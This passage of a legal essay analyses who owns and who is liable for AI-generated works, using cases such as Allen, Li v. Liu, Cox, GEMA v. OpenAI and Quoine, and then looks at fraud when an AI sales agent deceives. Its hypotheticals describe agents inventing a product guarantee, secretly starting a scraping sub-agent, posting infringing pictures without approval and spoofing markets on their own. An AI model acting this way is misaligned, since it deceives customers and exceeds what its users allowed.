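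Many users revise their prompts dozens or hundreds of times. The Copyright Office compared this to rolling the dice again, since each attempt produces more pictures to choose from without giving the user more control over any of them. The effort of revising doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that copyright rewards originality, not hard work. The Office also considers choosing the best result insufficient. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, had told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one has not painted it.

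Users can still own what they add. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn mask with roses into an image generator and asked for a photorealistic cyborg. The Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible. It also accepts creative edits to an AI image and creative arrangements of several images, such as the panels of a comic book. If the café owner wrote a verse for the poster, the bar can't copy that verse.

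The Office said its conclusion could change if new tools gave users more control. More automation could strengthen it, for instance where a system rewrites the user's prompt before generating anything. An agent can automate much more, writing every prompt, rejecting thirty drafts, and showing the owner only the finished poster.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is testing this reasoning in a Colorado federal court. In 2022, he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he selected one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. His application named him as the author and didn't mention AI, but the Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage. It was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the rest.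 Allen wanted to register the whole image, so the Office refused and he sued.

Allen says he was working towards an image he already had in mind. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* summarises his position as a denial that his prompts were like rolling dice. He also points out that photographers own pictures that depend heavily on luck. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a federal appeals court suggested that an engraver who slipped when startled by thunder could adopt the result as his own work.

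In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office replies that the engraver adopts his own accident, whereas Allen wants to adopt someone else's expression, in this case a machine's. It also cites Midjourney's user guide, which warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing it to explaining a magic trick. The refusal didn't help his case, because nobody can now check how much of the picture he had described.

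I think the government has the better argument about the Midjourney of 2022, but that argument may not hold for newer models. The government notes in a footnote to its brief that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. It says there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how the older system handled the last one. If the café owner can move the saxophonist to the left and keep everything else, each instruction builds on the one before, and the comparison with dice no longer works. The blog post *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) makes a related objection that the Office can't separate selecting and editing from repeated prompting.

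Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* case tracker had reported no ruling by June 2026. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell the Copyright Office to reconsider his application, not order it to register the picture.

### Britain gives the right to whoever made the arrangements

Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating it. The Act defines such a work as one with no human author, so it gives the copyright to someone who did not create the work. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, which is shorter than usual.

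RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a law firm's briefing, says that the person who made the arrangements will usually be whoever enters the prompts, which would be the café owner. But the main English case on the section favoured a developer. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a dispute about arcade pool games, the High Court held that the designer who had devised the appearance of the on-screen images and written the program had made the arrangements for them. The player had only played the game. The café owner did more than the player, because the poster would not exist without the request, but an agent's developer could still cite *Nova*.

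Section 9(3) may be removed, as the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, favours ending protection for works with no human author. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* explains that there is minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection or that it affects creativity. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that AI-assisted works with a human creative contribution would keep their copyright. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), the government has deferred its decision while it monitors developments, so the section remains law for now.

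### China accepts some prompting as creation

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached almost the opposite conclusion to the US Copyright Office on similar facts. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used the picture, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author, ordered Liu to apologise and awarded 500 yuan, about $70.

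Like the D.C. Circuit, the court required a human author and treated the software as a tool, but it found enough human creation in how Li had used the software. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and revised both after seeing the first result until the picture was right. The court saw these as aesthetic choices that reflected Li's own judgement, whereas the US Copyright Office would treat most of them as ideas that copyright doesn't protect.

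The court also rejected the developer as a possible author. The people who designed the model had made a tool. They did not intend to create this picture and had not decided its content in advance.

Chinese courts don't accept every copyright claim to AI-generated images. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer couldn't produce original records of creative choices made during the process. A user who wants copyright in China should therefore keep drafts and prompts. With an autonomous agent, though, a complete log might show only that the agent made all the choices.

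### Three ways to make the poster

The table applies the three approaches to the picture on the poster. No court has decided a case like the one in the last row, so the answers in that row are predictions.

| How the picture came about | United States | UK, section 9(3) | China, after *Li v. Liu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner types one short prompt and accepts the first image | Nobody | Probably the owner | Probably nobody, because the owner made so few choices |
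| The owner revises the prompts many times, selects an image and edits it by hand | The owner, for the edits only, unless Allen wins | The owner, as ordinary author or as the person who made the arrangements | Probably the owner, with good records |
| The agent drafts, selects and revises by itself | Nobody | The owner or the developer | Probably nobody |

If an agent that can spend money hires a human illustrator instead, the illustrator is normally the author in all three countries, and the café needs a contract to own the copyright. American law requires the illustrator's signature on any transfer of ownership. If the agent pays the invoice but doesn't get the required paperwork, the café may have permission to hang the poster but no right to stop the bar from copying it.

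### Does the developer gain what the user loses?

As the user's control falls, copyright in American law usually disappears rather than passing to the developer. The best argument for the developer starts from the Copyright Office's reasoning. If the user supplies only an idea and the system determines the expression, then the people who determined how the system behaves have the next best claim, because they chose the training data and tuned the model to produce certain kinds of picture. American courts have accepted a similar argument for video games. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), a federal appeals court protected a game's sights and sounds even though each player's moves changed what appeared on the screen.

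But the game's makers had created the spaceships and the landscape, and the player only affected the order in which they appeared. The agent's developer never imagined a saxophonist on a fire escape. The developer influences billions of pictures in a general way but doesn't control the expression in any one of them, which is roughly why the Beijing court rejected the developer as author in *Li v. Liu*. Developers have also shown little interest in holding the copyright. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, assign to the user whatever rights the company has in an output, though the company can't assign a copyright if none exists.

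A developer or deployer can own part of an output if it supplied recognisable expression. Suppose a design studio offers cafés an agent that builds every poster around the studio's hand-drawn characters. The studio keeps its copyright in those characters wherever they appear, just as Kashtanova kept copyright in the roses. The studio has that right because it drew the characters, regardless of how autonomous the agent is.

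The user's best argument for owning a fully autonomous agent's work is that a business may spend less on such work if rivals can copy it freely. The café owner also paid for the agent and is the only person likely to use the poster. Thaler made a version of the incentive argument, and the D.C. Circuit replied that people still have an incentive to create works with AI's help and that any remaining problem is for Congress. That answer is good enough for the poster, which the café needed anyway. It is less convincing for a studio that spends millions of dollars running agents for a year to make a film, although the studio could get some protection by having people write the script and edit the result.

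Claiming authorship also carries a risk for the user. To own the copyright in the drawing of the saxophonist, the café owner has to prove close control over how it was drawn. The records that prove this would also make it harder to blame the agent if the drawing turned out to be a copy.

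## Who infringes copyright when an agent copies?

Suppose the saxophonist on the café's poster is a close copy of a character from an animated film. Copyright protects distinctive characters as well as whole films, so the studio can sue whoever copied this one. Never having seen the film would be no defence for the café owner in the United States, where people can infringe copyright without knowing it. State of mind matters more when the studio sues someone over another person's copying, or asks for higher damages.

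| What the studio alleges | State of mind it must prove |
|---|---|
| Direct infringement: the defendant made, sold or displayed the copy | None, though many courts require "volitional conduct" |
| Contributory infringement: the defendant helped someone else to copy | An intention that others use the product or service to infringe |
| Vicarious infringement: the defendant could supervise someone else's copying and profited directly from it | None |
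| Wilfulness, which raises the maximum damages | Knowledge of the infringement or, in many courts, recklessness about it |

Since March 2026, it has been very hard to hold a developer liable for helping users copy. But the more an agent chooses for itself, the easier it is to argue that the developer, or the business running the agent, did the copying.

### Whose act is the copying?

The volition requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, automatically stored copies and passed them on. A federal court in California accepted that direct infringement needs no intent, but it required "some element of volition or causation" (quoted in National Law Review). The court held that making temporary copies along the way did not mean Netcom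 had caused the copying (*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, 2026). Courts mostly use the volition requirement to decide who did the copying, rather than to assess anyone's state of mind.

*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, applied the idea to television. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer West, states the rule that when technology automatically carries out a user's command, the volitional conduct is the user's.

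The Second Circuit contrasted this with asking a human employee to make a copy, where the employee does the copying. An AI agent has features of both. It is a machine, but the user gives it a request and leaves it to decide what to do.

In his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about streaming broadcast television, Justice Scalia argued that photocopiers and video-on-demand services both respond automatically to their customers, but that the video service can be directly liable because it chooses the content. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also treats selecting the material as one way to show volition. An agent that puts a film character on a poster without being asked has selected material, but neither court had to decide whether a machine's selection counts as the selection of the company that built or runs it.

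### Cox and the billion-dollar verdict

The leading case on helping others to infringe is now *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers, and some people used those connections to share pirated music. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to infringe.

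Cox's policy was to send warnings, then suspend service, and to consider ending it after 13 notices. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Sony complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified.

A jury found Cox liable for its subscribers' copying and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court overturned the finding of vicarious infringement because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing, but it ordered a new assessment of damages.

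The Supreme Court reversed that too. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), for example, file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a tool for piracy.
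- **A service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that appeals courts had for over 50 years accepted knowledge plus a material contribution as grounds for liability, and that the majority discarded this test without discussing those decisions.

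Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have allowed other grounds for liability, including aiding and abetting. (The Court's main recent decision on that doctrine, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, concerned terrorism.) In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, may have intentionally aided the shooting. But Cox knew only which connection an infringer had used. It couldn't tell which member of a household was responsible, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password.

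A company that hosts an AI agent usually knows much more than Cox did. It may hold the user's account details, the request, every action the agent took and the output. Under Sotomayor's approach, a developer that watched a customer use its agent to pirate films week after week could be liable. Under the majority's rule, the developer wouldn't be contributorily liable for knowing about the piracy unless it also encouraged it or built a service for it.

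Ochoa objects that the majority ignored a difference between products and services. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, but a service provider can learn that a particular customer is infringing and stop serving them. The objection is even stronger for hosted agents, because the provider could block a single request without cutting off the customer. Still, Ochoa is criticizing the current law, which the objection does not change.

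### What Cox changed for AI companies

Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* explains that the ruling helps AI developers because, like internet access and video recorders, general-purpose AI tools have substantial lawful uses. So a developer is not contributorily liable just because some users make infringing copies, provided it doesn't steer the tool towards infringement through marketing, design or other means.

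*Cox* soon affected a case against OpenAI. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein had allowed newspapers to pursue a contributory infringement claim against the company, relying partly on their allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). After *Cox*, the newspapers agreed to drop the claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that Stein dismissed it with prejudice, so they can't bring it again, and refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft.

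Companies that advertise carelessly still risk liability for inducement. MiniMax, a Chinese company, marketed its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in California. According to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the studios allege that MiniMax featured their characters in promotional material and sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park."

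Robertson's *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (2026) reports that one of the defendants, Nanonoble, cited *Cox* within weeks of the decision. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld nevertheless let the case proceed on 22 May 2026. He found the advertising sufficient to support a claim of inducement, as Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1911, when it held a film company liable for unauthorised screenings of *Ben Hur* because the company had advertised its film for that use.

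Midjourney, which faces a similar suit from the same studios, also relies on *Cox*. It argues that inducement requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. The studios are right about the law, so the dispute should depend on how Midjourney promoted its service.

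Another early ruling suggests where *Cox*'s protection may end. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, in which authors complained about scripts that NVIDIA allegedly gave customers for downloading a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA's wider software toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge examined the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. An agent's tools could be examined separately too, so a deployer that adds a tool for getting past paywalls could face a claim about that tool even if the rest of the agent has lawful uses.

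In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer said he had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and it ignored them all. The court let his claims proceed, distinguishing *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowing about infringement and failing to act isn't enough for liability, so developers' critics have reason not to rely on it too heavily. The *Grecco* ruling, like the one against MiniMax, also came before trial, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

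### When the agent picks the work

*Cox* concerns liability for somebody else's infringement. If the developer made the copy itself, the studio doesn't have to prove that the developer encouraged anyone or intended anything. Copyright owners therefore have a strong reason to argue that the system's operator is the direct infringer, and AI companies to argue that the user is.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has made the companies' argument most plainly. In February 2026, it asked a New York court to dismiss claims by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune over its answers. It said users' queries produced the answers, not "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports. It also described the newspapers' own queries as "highly atypical" and driven by the litigation.

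The argument works best for a user who pastes in a headline and asks for the full article. That user has chosen the work and requested a copy, much like a Cablevision customer pressing "record". The argument is weaker for a user who asks what happened in the Senate yesterday, because the search engine selects which newspapers to use and how much of each article to reproduce. The user may not know that a particular article exists until part of it appears on the screen.

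Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is being sued over this kind of retrieval. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains that Cohere's system looks up outside sources, including publishers' websites, and allegedly includes whole articles or long extracts in its answers. With retrieval turned off, the system often invents an article. Cohere asked the court to dismiss several claims, including the direct infringement claim over its summaries but not the one over verbatim copies. The court denied the whole request. It ruled on contributory liability before *Cox*, but the direct claims don't depend on that doctrine.

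The MiniMax ruling also let a direct claim over outputs proceed. The studios alleged that the pictures often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds "beyond what was specified in the prompt". This allegation helps their claim because it suggests that the system contributed much of the copied expression. The studios' lawyers had generated the sample pictures, but the judge still accepted them as plausible evidence that the service readily produces infringing images.

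Mukherjee and Chang imagine an agent, CreatorBot, that starts a second agent, ScraperBot, to collect material from the web without telling the user. They argue that this design moves responsibility towards the developer, who could have required the user's approval for each step. Their argument is convincing about blame, but it based contributory liability on knowledge, which *Cox* has since held to be insufficient. A copyright owner would now do better to argue that ScraperBot's copying was the direct act of whoever ran it.

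A strict reading of the volition requirement could leave nobody liable. Neither the user nor any employee of the developer chose the work, and the agent can't be a defendant. Contributory and vicarious claims would also fail, because both require a direct infringer. A court can avoid this result by giving weight to the word "causation" in *Netcom*. A company that runs a system which finds, selects and copies works plays a much larger part in the copying than one that passes on whatever its subscribers post.

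Infringement, unlike authorship, doesn't require creative control. A printer can infringe the copyright in a novel without having written or even read it. The Beijing Internet Court refused to treat a model's designers as authors roughly because they were too remote from any one picture, but that remoteness doesn't by itself rule out infringement by the developer.

*Netcom* and *Cablevision* both involved companies that operated the equipment that made the copies. If a developer hosts the agent, it is the natural defendant to a direct infringement claim. If the developer only supplies the model and another business deploys the agent on its own servers, direct liability is more likely to fall on that business because it operates the equipment.

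### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has rejected the argument that users are responsible for a chatbot's outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI said its models learn patterns and don't store the lyrics, and that no lyrics could appear without a user's input.

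On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, holding that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself a form of copying, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible because it had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and operated the service. The court also found that OpenAI was responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation, and that the specific content of the outputs came from the models because the prompts were simple.

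The Munich ruling goes further than the American argument about an agent that picks the work, because the court held the operator responsible even though users had asked for the lyrics. On that reasoning, an operator whose agent inserts lyrics that nobody requested has an even weaker defence. But the court emphasised that the prompts were simple, so the answer might differ if a user worked hard to extract a protected text, for instance by typing in half a song and demanding the rest. The reasoning about training data would also be less useful against an operator whose agent found the lyrics on a website.

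OpenAI's control mattered more than its state of mind. German law allows an injunction against an infringer who was not at fault, but damages require at least negligence. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted an injunction, damages and an order to disclose information, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court required OpenAI to prevent further infringement, although it acknowledged that removing data from a trained model is difficult.

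The judgment is not final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the regional court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify some of the same questions.

### What wilfulness adds

American copyright owners who registered their works in time can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 per work against a wilful infringer, and as little as $200 against someone who had no reason to think they were infringing.

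The jury in *Cox* awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion in total, which it could do only because it had found wilfulness. Without that finding, the maximum would have been about $300 million. Cox had also asked the Supreme Court to rule that knowing about another person's infringement doesn't make a defendant wilful. The Court didn't address the question directly, but Ochoa infers from the rest of the opinion that such knowledge wouldn't be enough.

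A direct infringer's wilfulness depends on its state of mind about its own copying, which can be difficult to establish when an agent did the work. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, the agent's log contains a warning of a "high probability of copyright infringement" at a particular web address. If nobody read the log, no employee knew about that infringement. But somebody designed the agent to continue after such warnings, and if the company knew they were common, a jury could find that design decision reckless.

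### The owner asks for Chewbacca

The café owner types "Chewbacca playing the saxophone, for our jazz night" and prints the result. The prompt resembles one in the studios' complaint against Midjourney, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which the European Audiovisual Observatory says produced a recognisable Chewbacca.

The owner is almost certainly a direct infringer, because they chose the character, ordered the picture and hung it up to attract customers. A fair use defence, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody, would be weak for an ordinary advertisement. There is also a serious risk that a court would find the infringement wilful, since few people believe that a business may use a *Star Wars* character without asking. It makes no difference if the agent chose the lettering, background and printer, because the owner requested the infringing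 part.

The developer has a good defense to a contributory infringement claim. *Cox* protects it even if it knew that many users make such requests, unless it promoted its agent with pictures of famous characters, as MiniMax allegedly did. Failing to install a filter would not by itself make the developer liable, because in *Grokster* the Supreme Court treated the absence of filters as evidence of intent only in combination with other evidence.

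The direct claim against the developer is a closer question. The developer will say that the owner selected Chewbacca and that its system followed the command, as Cablevision's did. The studio will reply that the owner supplied only a name, while the system supplied the face and the fur. Cablevision's system, by contrast, added nothing to the broadcasts its customers recorded. The Copyright Office denied the user authorship because prompts leave most of the expression to the machine, and that reasoning would support the studio. Several people can be liable for the same infringement, so a court doesn't have to choose between the owner and the developer.

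### The owner asks for a campaign

This time the owner uses an agent that a small marketing company built on another developer's model. The owner tells it, "Promote our jazz night online this month, and don't use anyone else's characters." The agent makes twenty pictures and posts them to the café's account. One shows a golden robot playing the trumpet, and it looks very much like C-3PO.

If the owner reviewed and approved the pictures, publishing the robot was the owner's own act and is direct infringement, even if the owner has never seen *Star Wars*. If the agent posted everything without asking, the owner selected nothing and has a much stronger argument that publishing the robot wasn't the owner's volitional act. The studio would answer that the picture appeared on the café's account as the café's advertisement. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge people who use AI agents by objective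 standards might support the studio, but it isn't existing copyright law.

The studio could also claim vicarious infringement, which doesn't require knowledge of the infringement. Proprietors have long been liable for some infringements by the people they hire. Ochoa quotes a 1976 congressional report that rejected an exemption for owners of establishments where independent contractors perform music unlawfully. If the café can be liable for the songs its jazz band plays, it isn't obvious why it should escape liability for its advertising. But the studio would need to show that the marketing company or the developer infringed directly and that the café profited from the infringement itself. The robot picture was one of twenty and may not have sold any tickets.

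The marketing company is in a worse position. It ran the agent, decided whether anyone would check the pictures, and sold the campaign. A traditional advertising agency that delivered a copied drawing would be liable even if its designer had copied it unconsciously, and it would be odd to treat this company better because it replaced the designer with software. *Cox* doesn't help the company, because the studio accuses it of making the copy, not of helping the café make one.

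The developer's liability depends largely on where the picture was made. If the developer's servers generated the robot, the studio can argue that the developer also infringed directly, and the Munich court's reasoning about training and architecture would support that argument. If the marketing company had downloaded the model and run it independently, the developer would look more like a tool supplier, and *Cox* would strongly protect it.

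In the refund story, an owner who forbade lying was usually safe from a fraud conviction. Here, an owner who banned the use of other people's characters can still be liable for direct infringement, but the ban is good evidence that the infringement wasn't wilful. That evidence no longer helps if the studio writes to complain and the owner leaves the picture online.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that holding users strictly liable for every infringement is unjust and ineffective, because a model can lead even a careful user to infringe. It proposes that the model's provider pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Many AI services already promise to cover the copyright liability of users who follow certain restrictions. Such a promise could protect the owner who asked for a campaign, but the owner who asked for Chewbacca would probably have broken those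 restrictions.

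## Whose knowledge counts when an agent deceives?

The furniture supplier that refunded the café's undamaged chairs now buys an AI agent to handle its own sales. The managers tell the agent to sell £50,000 of stock by the end of June. A hotel asks whether one type of chair can stay outdoors all winter, and the agent replies that it carries a ten-year weather guarantee, which the supplier has never offered. The hotel buys sixty of the chairs, and by March most of them have split.

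### Which parts of fraud are missing?

A victim who sues for fraud usually has to prove five things, and the hotel can easily prove three of them.

| What the hotel must prove | In the sale of the chairs |
|---|---|
| A false statement | The chat log contains it |
| Scienter: knowledge that the statement was false or, in many courts, recklessness about whether it was true | No person knew that the agent had promised a guarantee |
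| An intention that the hotel rely on the statement | The managers wanted customers to believe the agent, but had no intention about this promise |
| Reliance | The hotel asked about the weather, got its answer and then ordered |
| Loss | Most of sixty chairs |

Scienter is the main obstacle. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tramway company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams, although it still needed official consent, which it largely failed to get. The House of Lords held that this wasn't fraud because the directors honestly believed what they wrote, even if they had no good reason to. The supplier's managers didn't even know that anyone had mentioned a guarantee. They would be more likely to be liable if they had told the agent to say whatever closes the sale, since that shows indifference to the truth of everything it says afterwards.

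A prosecutor would have the same difficulty, because England's Fraud Act 2006 and the American wire fraud statute both require a dishonest state of mind. Neither requires that anyone believed the lie or lost money.

The supplier's staff did know that the chairs had no guarantee, so the hotel might ask the court to combine their knowledge with the agent's statement. English courts refused to do this with two humans in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The seller of a bungalow knew it had a history of subsidence, and his estate agent, who didn't, recommended it to the buyers. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, said that two innocent states of mind don't add up to a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

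The result changes if the person who knows the truth deliberately keeps the speaker ignorant. In *Ludgater v Love* (1881), a man knew his sheep were diseased, hid this from his son and sent him to sell them. The son honestly told the buyer they were sound, and the father was liable for fraud. A supplier that removed the words "indoor use only" from the files its agent could read, hoping the agent would reassure customers, would be doing much the same.

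### Quoine and the programmer's mind

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. The case concerned mistake rather than fraud. A court may treat a contract as void if one party knows that the other is seriously mistaken about its terms, but in *Quoine*, two computer systems had made the contracts while no human was watching.

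B2C2, a trading firm, sold cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's software calculated prices from the orders already on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders to do this, so he gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which did about 98% of the market-making on its exchange. The program was cut off from outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly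 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price, so the contracts were void for mistake. Four of the five judges disagreed. They asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone who was mistaken would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only when the program was written. Boonen had chosen the price to keep his program running, and the majority found that he didn't have the required knowledge.

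Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw that price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he didn't think B2C2 should keep the money just because no human had been watching.

The majority's test suits B2C2's software because the software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input and couldn't develop its own responses. As RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, the majority considered the programmer's knowledge relevant because such programs generally do only what they were programmed to do. Boonen typed in the number 10 himself, so it made sense to ask him why he chose it.

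No person wrote the agent's ten-year weather guarantee. The majority's test works when the programmer can predict the program's behaviour from its rules, and nobody can do that with an agent that composes its own sales pitch. Just Security notes that generative models often respond differently to the same input, but a developer could make a model give identical answers every time and still have no idea what it would tell the hotel.

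It is also unclear who would count as the programmer. Boonen was a director of the firm that used his software, so his knowledge was easy to attribute to the firm. Here, the agent's developer trained the model, while the supplier's managers set the sales target and may never have seen the code. Still, the period the majority chose would help later victims. If the supplier learned in May that its agent was inventing guarantees and left it running, that knowledge would count against the supplier in every later sale.

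Mance's approach works better for an agent that adapts, because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted what the agent would do. An honest supplier who read the chat log would see immediately that the hotel had been misled. That is a good reason to make the supplier return the money, but a poor basis for finding fraud, since its managers hadn't read the log when they made the sale.

### Programs built to mislead

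In market manipulation cases, a program's design can be the best evidence of intent. Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. Congress expressly prohibited it in commodity futures markets in 2010.

The following year, commodities trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs. To buy cheaply, they placed a small order to buy and several large orders to sell, which made supply look larger than it was. The price fell, the small order went through, and the programs cancelled the large ones, often within a fraction of a second. They then did the reverse to sell at a higher price. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months.

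In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud. His programmer, Jeremiah Park, had testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy to "pump" the market and that the programs were designed to avoid filling them. On one exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled but fewer than 0.1% of his large ones. Automation made his intent easier to prove because a person who cancels an order by hand can claim to have changed their mind, but Coscia had the cancellations programmed in advance.

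Prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, a software developer whose company built a trading program for Navinder Sarao. Sarao was a British trader whose spoofing American authorities linked to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. One feature of the program kept moving his orders to the back of the queue, so other traders could see them but would rarely trade with them. The government charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At his trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy after hearing the prosecution's evidence, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and the government dropped the case.

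Coscia wanted the deception and specified how it would work. Thakkar built a feature that a client had requested, and the prosecution had to prove that he wanted to help the client commit a crime. Even a developer who writes a suspicious feature at a client's request can therefore be hard to convict, and the developer of a general-purpose agent hasn't even written such a feature. If a user tells an agent to make money trading futures and it starts spoofing on its own, its orders might look like Coscia's, but no programmer like Jeremiah Park could explain who had asked for a decoy.

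A user who chooses to deceive can't use automation as a defense, however extensive it is. According to a 2024 indictment, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, acquired hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and used bots to stream them billions of times, collecting more than $10 million in royalties. He allegedly calculated that 1,040 accounts could produce 661,440 streams a day, and spread the streams over many songs to keep any single track from attracting attention. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote in an email, to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. Although the production and streaming were automated, the alleged plan to pass the bots off as listeners was Smith's.

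### Rules that don't ask about knowledge

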